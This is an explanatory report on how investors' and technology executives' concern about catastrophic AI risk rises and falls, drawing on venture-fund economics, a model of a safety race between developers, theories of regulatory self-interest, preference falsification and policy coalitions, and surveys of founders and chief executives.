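# How concern about AI risk gains and loses support among investors and technology leaders

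## Who the investors and technology leaders are, and what counts as support

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers have argued about it for decades. It became a public issue in the technology business too in 2023, when executives and investors who were building or funding AI said they thought the danger was real. Some have kept that view, while others have dropped it, reversed it or come back to it.

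The opinions of investors and technology leaders carry unusual weight because they help decide how fast companies build AI. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) for the second quarter reports that AI companies took $355.9 billion, or 86% of all venture investment in the United States, in the first half of 2026. "Technology elites" is a convenient name for the people who direct capital and companies on this scale.

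### The concern, and the wider label people confuse it with

Concern about AI risk covers two dangers. The first is that a person or a state uses a very capable system to do harm they could not have done before, such as designing a pathogen. The second is that a system acts against its makers' intent and is too capable for anyone to stop. In this report, AI safety means the research, rules and company practices that aim to reduce either danger.

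Responsible AI is a wider label that covers bias, privacy, reliability and compliance with the law, and it need not include catastrophic risk. A bank whose lending model turns down applicants from one part of town has a serious responsible-AI problem, but nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. Work on responsible AI and work on catastrophic risk overlap in practice, since careful testing helps with both.

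In ordinary business talk, "safety" can mean either stopping AI from entrenching social biases or protecting humanity from a threat. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (December 2023) used the word for both. This ambiguity makes some apparent support hard to interpret. General Catalyst and other venture firms had set up a self-regulation effort, Responsible Innovation Labs, which announced AI guidelines after feedback from the US Commerce Department. A firm could endorse such guidelines without having any view on extinction.

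### The groups whose positions matter

Venture partners run the firms that buy stakes in young companies, and a small number of them control a lot of the money. According to NVCA (2026), the trade body of American venture capital, the ten largest funds took in 32.9% of the money venture funds raised in 2025, up from 13% in 2021. The first-quarter issue of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) put five firms' share of new commitments at 73.1%. One or two huge funds can swing a single quarter's figure, but it points in the same direction. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures are among a few dozen people whose statements about AI founders find hard to ignore when they are looking for money.

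Hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and large corporations also put money into venture deals. They joined roughly 30% of American deals in 2025, and NVCA estimates that they contributed $80–100 billion or more, at least a quarter of the year's $320 billion total. In the same release, NVCA also credits them with 83% of deal value, but the two figures are consistent only if the 83% counts the full value of every deal they joined.

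The executives of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are a much smaller group: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. Anthropic is the most interesting case for studying whether people stay concerned about AI risk when they profit from AI. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders now own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the price of its November 2026 share sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They also hold 50.1% of the votes through a joint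 company.

Chip and cloud executives run companies that sell computing power to frontier developers and often own shares in them. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet bought shares in a private placement alongside the public sale. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A slowdown in AI development could therefore reduce both a supplier's orders and the value of its shares in the developer.

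Jensen Huang led Nvidia for 33 years until he resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia announced that its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive that day. Any comments Huang made about AI risk before then were made as head of the company.

A far larger group is the founders who build products on other companies' models. The best-known success is Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion. PitchBook-NVCA estimates that 5,674 American companies, in AI and other fields, raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, and notes that existing models save founders the work of training their own. A law about how businesses use AI would affect these founders directly, while a law about how frontier developers train models would affect most of them indirectly, through the price and release date of the models they rent. These founders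 may therefore not agree with the frontier developers on every bill.

Large donors mostly come from the groups above. Andreessen Horowitz said in December 2023 that it would start giving money to members of Congress who shared its pro-technology aims. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, have instead funded AI safety research. Both were also early investors in Anthropic, so it is hard to separate donors with a financial interest from those without one.

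### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, foundations and wealthy families. The firm's managing partners choose which companies to invest in. They usually charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and keep about a fifth of any profit. A fund lasts about ten years. The managing partners buy stakes in the first few years and then wait for an "exit", when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. Until then most of the gain is unrealized, and the wait can be long. NVCA counted 859 private American companies worth at least $1 billion each, of which only 30 to 40 had an exit in 2025.

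Limited partners accept the wait because they expect to beat the stock market. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) puts the usual target at 5 to 8 percentage points a year above an index. If the index returned 7% a year, limited partners would want at least 12–15%. Over ten years, $100 million grows to about $197 million at 7%, $311 million at 12% and $405 million at 15%.

Very few companies produce returns like that, so a fund depends on its exceptions. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail completely and seven return $10 million each, for a total of $70 million. To reach $311 million before fees, the last company has to bring in $241 million, or 48 times the original stake. Investors call this pattern the power law. The 2026 market is an extreme case. PitchBook-NVCA expected the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to generate more value than all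 exits of American venture-backed companies since 2000, while many investors would see nothing from any of the three. The pattern did not ease in the third quarter, when about a third of the world's venture money went to 27 companies, according to Crunchbase data in National Law Review's *Billion-Dollar Rounds Steal the Show, but Mask a Narrowing Market* (2026).

This arithmetic makes a partner very sensitive to anything that caps or delays the payout from the biggest winner. If everything in the fund above paid out after twelve years instead of ten, the dollars would be the same, but the annual return would drop from 12% to just under 10%. A two-year delay is therefore long for a partner whose fund is in its eighth year and who has to ask the same limited partners for the next fund, though it may seem short to someone thinking about the survival of the species.

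### The camps of December 2023

The split that Axios described at the end of 2023 was over whether a future threat to humanity from AI was plausible or science fiction, whether "safety" was a proper aim or mostly a cover for censorship, and whether AI needed its own laws. One side consisted of investors and founders who wanted guardrails. Commentators tied the most worried of them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The other side embraced accelerationism, the view that faster AI development is itself good and that most restraints on it do harm. Its online wing, "e/acc" (short for effective accelerationism), accused its opponents of wanting to deny humanity the benefits of AI. Ben Horowitz, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called the firm "non-partisan, one-issue voters". His partner Marc Andreessen responded "Absolutely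 not" to the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge.

The picture is useful as history, but a person's position on one of the three disagreements never had to match their position on the others. A chief executive can think extinction is quite possible and still oppose a particular bill because she thinks it is badly drafted or expects it to give the lead to a less careful rival. Another can find talk of extinction absurd and still welcome a law on discrimination. Some investors also put loyalty to a founder ahead of loyalty to any camp. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Vinod Khosla wrote that his firm wanted Altman back but would support him in whatever he did next.

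Axios also argued that the people on both sides were venture capitalists whose incentives were more alike than the feud suggested, and that their declared values served partly to market their firms to founders. The article doesn't test the marketing claim, but it is plausible because firms compete hard for the few companies that make a fund successful. That is a reason not to assume that a person's camp label reflects what they believe.

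### Belief, statement, commitment and act

"Support" for concern about AI risk can mean four different things.

A private belief is what someone actually thinks, for instance that the chance of catastrophe this century is one in ten. Outsiders cannot see it. A public statement is what the person says in an interview, an essay or a post. It may be sincere, but making it requires little sacrifice. A formal commitment is a promise definite enough for others to check, such as a signed pledge, a published company policy or a clause in a charter. A sacrifice is an act in which a person or company gives up money, revenue, control or time, such as holding back a finished product or turning down a contract.

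The reason for considering cost comes from the study of international conflict. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when everyone knows they have a reason to bluff. A costly signal can help because a sincere person will accept a cost that a bluffer probably won't. The paper takes two types of costly signal from earlier work by the political scientist James Fearon. With sunk costs, the sender bears the cost immediately and cannot recover it. With tied hands, the sender bears a cost only after going back on the signal.

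CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. It takes sunk costs, tied hands, installment costs and reducible costs from the scholarly literature. Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back. CSET's examples include an investment in models whose workings people can understand. Reducible costs make companies harder to judge, because safety work that also makes a product more reliable, or wins over cautious corporate customers, may pay for itself and is then weaker evidence of what the company would give up.

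CSET counts public commitments themselves as costly signals. For executives and investors, it works better to separate commitments from costly acts, because a signer loses nothing by making a pledge unless she breaks it and somebody notices and penalizes her. The size of a sacrifice should also be judged against the person's wealth. The average Anthropic founder's stake was worth about $21 billion at the offer price. A $20 million gift, though generous by most standards, would be about a tenth of one percent of that, which makes it a weak test of conviction.

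A position is durable if a person or company still acts on it after time has passed and the incentives have changed. A company that keeps a promise for three years with no incentive to break it has shown little durability. A person who reverses her position may have done so because of new evidence, but it is hard to tell that apart from reversing because she had more to lose by keeping it.

The same person can score high on some measures of support and low on others. In an invented case, a founder privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and says so publicly whenever she is invited to speak. Her company has no written safety policy, but in 2024 she holds back a model for four months of extra testing and loses $30 million in sales. She scores high on belief, statement and costly act, and zero on commitment. Two years later, with a rival caught up and her investors impatient,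 she releases the next model without the extra tests. She still gives the same speech, so her score for statement stays high while her score for costly act falls.

### Chronology

These dates are for orientation only.

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most capable models.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
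- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- December 2023: Andreessen Horowitz announces that it will donate to members of Congress who share its aims.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- August 2025: Technology investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on US elections).
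- Early 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out in public over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.
- September 2026: Heads of AI companies argue openly over whether to slow development.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

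## What theory predicts about incentives, coalitions and sudden shifts

The five theories below come from economics, sociology and political science. Only one is about AI, and none is about venture capital. Each gives a different reason why someone's position on AI risk might not match their actions, or might change quickly. Their predictions sometimes conflict, which makes it possible to check the theories against what investors and executives have done.

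### The investor's payoff

A partner at a $100 million fund who sincerely believes there is a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone might still buy shares in a frontier developer. An example with invented numbers shows why.

A developer is raising $10 billion. After allowing for everything that could go wrong, investors expect to make 30% more than they would elsewhere. The partner thinks the money will speed up development enough to raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11%. She is considering a $5 million stake, which is 0.05% of the total. She expects other investors to replace 95% of her money if she declines.

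The stake has an expected gain of $1.5 million. It raises the risk of a catastrophe by one in four million, which is 0.05% of one percentage point multiplied by the 5% of her money that nobody would replace. If a catastrophe would wipe out the fund's other $95 million, the extra risk costs the fund about $24 on average.

The 10% chance of catastrophe that worried her hardly affects the decision. A catastrophe would destroy her fund whether or not she had bought the shares, so buying them can add at most the $5 million she paid to her loss. It would also destroy whatever she might have bought instead. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, similarly assumes that ordinary people in a revolution each have so little influence on which side wins that they treat the outcome as given and think about their own gains and losses. Sam Altman put the investor's version more bluntly in June 2015,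 while he was co-founding OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first.

The calculation changes greatly if the partner counts other people's lives. One in four million, multiplied by eight billion people, is 2,000 expected deaths, which is far too much harm to accept for $1.5 million. So the small size of her effect excuses her only if she cares about nothing but her own fund, or if she thinks other investors would replace every dollar, which investors have an obvious incentive to believe.

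A very large owner may reason differently even if it is just as selfish. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund with $1 trillion spread across the world economy is considering providing half of the same $10 billion round. Its expected gain is $1.5 billion. If other investors would replace only half of its money, investing raises the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, and the expected loss on the rest of its holdings is about $2.5 billion. The fund does better by staying out, or by investing and using its influence to get more testing. The result depends on the assumptions, though. If others would replace more than about 70% of its money, the fund gains by investing. Its other holdings would also benefit if AI made the whole economy grow faster.

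If this account is right, how worried a small fund's partners are about AI risk should barely predict whether they invest in frontier developers, and the largest diversified owners should press harder for caution than small funds do. The account would be wrong about small funds if worried partners regularly turned down stakes they expected to be profitable.

### The race between developers

An executive at a frontier developer can't plausibly claim that their effect is as small as one in four million. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why such an executive might still cut corners on safety.

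Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because safety slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

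A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity: at 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, µ, is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, don't know how capable either of them is. Both start at complete safety, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth nearly 1 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But it also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers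 its safety, and its rival does the same.

As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The teams stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut in safety would both be 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now one in two, and each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed completely safe.

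With n teams, the general formula for this case is s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
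| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make things worse in every column. (There is one exception outside the table. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.)

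Information about capability can make disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. This suggests that publishing test results on every company's models could increase the danger, though in practice it may also reduce mistrust.

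All the teams in this model know the exact odds of disaster and consider no outcome worse, yet they still cut safety. Merging teams, reducing enmity or agreeing on limits that bind everyone would therefore help, but convincing executives that the risk is real would not. A sincere executive in this model would race while asking for common rules, even though this may look hypocritical.

The model leaves out a lot. Its teams run one race, while real companies release a series of AI systems and can learn from smaller accidents. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* also objected, reasonably, that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. If customers won't buy an unreliable system, some safety work pays for itself. Developers then trade speed for safety only in the remaining work, such as holding back a finished system because of a danger that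 no customer would notice.

The theory predicts that a leading developer will test less as its rivals catch up and more as it pulls ahead, and that it will cut testing further when the chief executives are hostile to each other. If a company slowed down alone, with a hostile rival close behind and no commercial gain from slowing, that would be strong evidence that something other than the race was motivating it.

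### Bootleggers, Baptists and the charge of self-interest

The race model assumes that executives' fear of disaster is genuine. Many critics instead think companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business, and they can draw on a respectable theory.

As a government economist, Yandle was puzzled that companies didn't always oppose expensive regulations and occasionally even feared losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he concluded that industries want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a rule can provide all three while appearing to serve the public. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they faced no legal competition that day.

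The idea belongs to a wider literature on regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler tried to predict which interest groups would succeed at this. Yandle added that politicians need a moral argument they can use in public as well as money, and that somebody has to supply it.

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* gave a better way to spot a bootlegger, by looking at the details of the rule. A bootlegger wants to limit competition, so he would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, though a Baptist might. The 1977 Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Environmental groups were mostly pleased, and so were producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner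 western coal. Yandle advises watching for rules that prescribe a particular technology, treat new plants more harshly than old ones or exempt existing producers.

Suppose an AI law requires tests and reports that cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for a startup that takes in $50 million. The large developer could sincerely support the law and also be glad if the startup gave up. But if the law applies only to companies that spend billions on training, only the large developer pays.

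Critics usually make this charge alongside two others. They say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making the product sound powerful, and that it distracts from harm AI is doing now. According to Obsolete, the argument became popular on the left before Ted Cruz and JD Vance took up versions of it, and it returned in September 2026 when heads of AI companies argued about slowing down.

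Obsolete collected what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about AI by late 2024 and found that most of them played down the danger. If doomsday talk helped their companies, they should have joined in. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current head of one of these companies who said explicitly that AI could end humanity. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg worried about what lawmakers would think of companies like Facebook, so he evidently didn't expect the warnings to bring him friendly regulation.

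This evidence is strong against the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy but weaker against the narrower charge that OpenAI and Anthropic benefit, because rules that help a frontier developer could easily hurt a company that sells chips or advertising.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the claims about hype and distraction premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Technology executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives also had a lot of influence over policy in their industries, and they usually gained it while playing down risks. Politicians also continued to address current harms. Gavin Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes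 and similar problems, and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so the paper isn't a disinterested assessment. It also concedes that concern about extinction could cause some distraction, and that executives who push for self-regulation certainly could. A lack of evidence that talk of extinction raises investment doesn't show that it has no effect, because nobody can observe the same AI boom with executives who kept quiet about extinction.

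The most persuasive reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is about timing. If they were marketing, they should have become more prominent as OpenAI gained more to protect. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was still months from existing, and he had no market share to protect. Musk's warnings are about as old. In September 2024, when OpenAI had a great deal to protect, Altman published an essay about the future of AI that didn't mention extinction.

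Even a sincere early warning can serve the interests of the person who gives it. It can help a new lab recruit idealistic researchers and donors, and the person may later find that a safety rule would be useful to them. In Yandle's theory, the same person can be both a bootlegger and a Baptist. The theory also has little bearing on whether the danger is real, since a bootlegger can be right about the harm that alcohol does.

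Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that Yandle's original article leaves out voters, whose anger might give politicians a reason to pass a law that no company asked for.

The self-interest theory predicts that a developer will support safety bills that hurt its rivals more than itself, and oppose bills with the same purpose when it would bear most of the cost. The theory would be wrong about a company that repeatedly supported bills that cost it more than they cost its competitors, and gained neither customers nor political favour in return.

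### Thresholds and hidden opinions

Whether someone speaks publicly about catastrophic risk depends partly on how many others are doing so. The explanations so far have treated each person's decision more or less separately, or as part of a race. The first venture partner who calls for limits on AI may lose founders to competing firms, but that is less likely to happen to a partner who speaks after dozens of others have.

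In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement, then the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

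If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, someone still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter warns that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. *Threshold Models Revised*, a later paper by Macy and Evtushenko, credits him with moving sociologists' attention from a group's average level of interest to how interest varies within the group.

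Suppose 100 technology executives are each deciding whether to say that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. Now suppose the executive with a threshold of 1 is about to sell shares to the public, and her lawyers persuade her to wait until two others have spoken. One person speaks, the other 99 stay silent, and journalists conclude that the industry isn't worried. If any other executive decided to speak regardless of the rest, there would be two speakers, which is enough for those with a threshold of 2, and everyone else would follow in turn without learning anything new about AI.

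Kuran explains why such shifts surprise even the people involved. He distinguishes a private preference, which someone would reveal in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. People often falsify their preferences because they gain from agreeing with the stronger side, though hiding what they think also causes them psychological discomfort. As the other side grows, agreeing with it becomes more rewarding.

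Here is the same idea with invented scores. Suppose an executive is privately afraid of AI. Staying silent brings her 6 points of goodwill from her investors and peers, minus 3 for the discomfort of hiding her view, for a total of 3. Speaking out would bring her 2, so she stays silent. After several colleagues have spoken out, silence brings only 5 points of goodwill, or 2 after the discomfort, while speaking out brings 4. She then speaks out, and to everyone else she seems to have suddenly changed her mind.

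Kuran developed the theory to explain revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA thought the Shah of Iran was very secure, and 16 months later he was in exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had told close associates that the Shah would survive. Afterwards people found many reasons why the regime had been bound to fall, because Iranians could now say openly what they had disliked about it. Explanations written in hindsight deserve suspicion, including those of why technology leaders "inevitably" turned towards concern about AI risk or away from it.

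People can exaggerate their concern about AI as well as hide it. When concern is respectable, some people will express more of it than they feel, and they will be the first to go quiet when the mood changes. Kuran expects the people with the strongest private convictions to hold out longest, because pretending is hardest for them.

Kuran assumes that even the most influential person carries little weight, but a statement from Altman or Dario Amodei might matter more than one from fifty venture partners. The theory also makes it too easy to explain any outcome after the fact by inventing suitable thresholds. Evidence of private opinion would make it testable. If the theory is right, anonymous answers should differ noticeably from public statements, and executives should change position in bursts after other people speak. If private and public views matched, and executives changed their minds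 at different times in response to technical results, ordinary persuasion would be a better explanation.

### Slow beliefs and quick alliances

Kuran takes private preferences as given. The political scientist Paul Sabatier was more interested in the beliefs themselves and in how people who share them work together over ten years or more. The advocacy coalition framework, which he developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, divides beliefs into three levels. Sabatier and Christopher Weible describe these levels in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007).

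Deep core beliefs are about human nature, the relative importance of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply such values to a whole area of policy, for instance how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare counts. They are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs are about narrower matters, such as a programme's detailed rules or budget. People need less evidence to change these, and fewer allies have to agree.

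In AI policy, a deep core belief might be that technological progress is good in itself. The belief that AI could kill everyone and that governments should therefore control its development belongs to the policy core. The deadline for companies to report a serious incident is a secondary matter.

Coalitions form mainly around the policy core, so opponents can agree about a detail without becoming allies. People around Lake Tahoe disagreed about whether to develop land or preserve it, but both sides might accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. Shared opposition to a policy can also hide a disagreement. In California, commercial and recreational fishers together opposed new marine protected areas, but they disagreed about the cause of the problem, and their coalition split into two groups that coordinated separately.

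People who want stricter rules for AI may also want them for different reasons. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, a conference paper by Müller-Perron and a co-author, finds two coalitions during Joe Biden's presidency, one that wanted minimal regulation and one that wanted stricter controls. But *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds three outlooks in AI manifestos: those of people who fear extinction, accelerationists, and critical scholars who see today's harms as a product of inequality. Those who fear extinction and the critical scholars might support the same bill, but each group for reasons that the other finds unconvincing or even harmful.

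Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argues that accelerationists and AI safety advocates could make a deal on federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws, because both expect AI to transform the world. Sabatier's idea of the "devil shift" gives a reason to expect trouble with such deals. People remember defeats better than victories and come to see their opponents as more wicked and powerful than they are, so each side treats even a reasonable offer as a trick.

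The framework is less suited to AI because scholars developed it for mature policy areas, where specialists and organizations have worked on the same problem for a long time. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues ask whether the distinction between core and secondary beliefs holds for new issues such as fracking. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found that early AI policy had broad support from both American parties, partly because no settled coalitions existed yet. Some of the alliances of 2023 may therefore have formed before their members had worked out what they disagreed about.

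An executive who gives up a belief in catastrophic risk within two years is hard to explain with Sabatier's framework. A defender of the framework could say that the belief was never one of her core beliefs or, borrowing from Kuran, that she still holds it but is hiding it. Either explanation could be true, but because they could reconcile any reversal with the framework, each needs independent evidence, such as private messages or what she wrote before she had anything to gain.

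The framework's predictions about alliances are better supported. It predicts that people who share a view of the danger will stay together even after they lose, and that people who agree only about the details of one bill will separate when the next bill has different details. An alliance that lasted through three or four bills, even though its members disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone, would be hard to explain with this framework.

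## What surveys and interviews find

Kuran's theory gives researchers a reason to question executives anonymously, because someone who keeps quiet in public may answer honestly when nobody can identify her. But the right people are hard to reach. Most surveys of technology elites cover only people who came to an event, signed a letter or already knew the organisers, and very few ask about catastrophe.

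### The politics of technology founders in 2017

The most careful sample predates the AI boom. In the last week of February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives picked at random from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). Of the 4,245 people they approached, 691 (16%) responded. About 600 of those were American citizens or residents, and most were millionaires. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public for comparison.

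The founders were mostly Democrats. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. Most supported higher taxes on people who earn more than $1 million a year (83%) and universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But their views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors. Most thought it was too hard to fire workers (82%) and that the government shouldn't regulate Uber as strictly as taxis (70%).

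Everyone also chose one of four statements, each combining a view on whether the government should tightly regulate business with a view on whether it should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes:

| Closest view | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute, don't regulate | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
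| Regulate, don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Founders' dislike of regulation does not seem to come only from a wish to protect their own profits. Broockman and his co-authors asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% said Uber's increase was fair and 96% said the florists' was, though florists are outside their industry. About 60% of the public, in both parties, thought the florists' increase was unfair.

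A second experiment varied the wording of the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good". Founders agreed more strongly when the statement named the technology industry, but so did Democratic donors, whose agreement rose somewhat more. Computer science students at Stanford held many of the founders' views before they had companies to protect, while biology students at the same university did not. Broockman and colleagues conclude that a liking for markets and entrepreneurs has an effect of its own, but they don't conclude that money is irrelevant.

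A founder who opposes an AI safety bill may therefore be opposing regulation in general, as he would with a bill on flower prices, so his opposition is weak evidence of whether he thinks AI could kill everyone. Support for a strict law is stronger evidence of his views on AI risk, because it goes against the usual politics of his profession. The result also favours Sabatier's idea of deep core beliefs over a purely self-interested explanation of why the industry resists rules.

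The survey is old, though, and its questions about new technology were about things like drones and self-driving cars. Its data on political parties may be the most outdated, since Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were backing Trump by August 2024, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024).

The same article covers a survey of venture capitalists on the other side. About 800 had signed a letter supporting Kamala Harris, and 225 of them filled in an anonymous questionnaire. Of those 225, 97% wanted leaders who were "knowledgeable about technologies like AI and crypto to build effective regulations". An investor who wanted strict AI rules could agree with that, and so could one who thought the current regulators were ignorant and should leave AI alone. Even with clearer wording, the survey would have covered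 only Harris supporters who chose to respond.

### Chief executives on the end of humanity

In June 2023 the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld asked 119 chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 34% said it could do so in ten years, 8% said it could in five years, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". The 42% in headlines is the sum of the first two figures.

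The 42% is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity, whether they put the chance at one in two or one in a thousand. The three reported answers also add up to 100%, so the results include nobody who thought the danger was real but thirty years away, or who didn't know. A Politico poll of American adults in September 2026 did distinguish between levels of risk. It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

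Sonnenfeld asked separately whether the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated, and 58% said it wasn't. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the executives, about 19 people, said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated. They may have taken "catastrophe" to mean mass unemployment or widespread fake news, or they may have answered without much thought.

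Fortune (2023) noted that the summit was invitation-only. The guests came from companies such as Walmart, Coca-Cola and Xerox, which mostly buy AI rather than develop it. They met a few weeks after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, when the subject was widely covered in the news. The poll is a useful record of how seriously some of corporate America took the idea that month.

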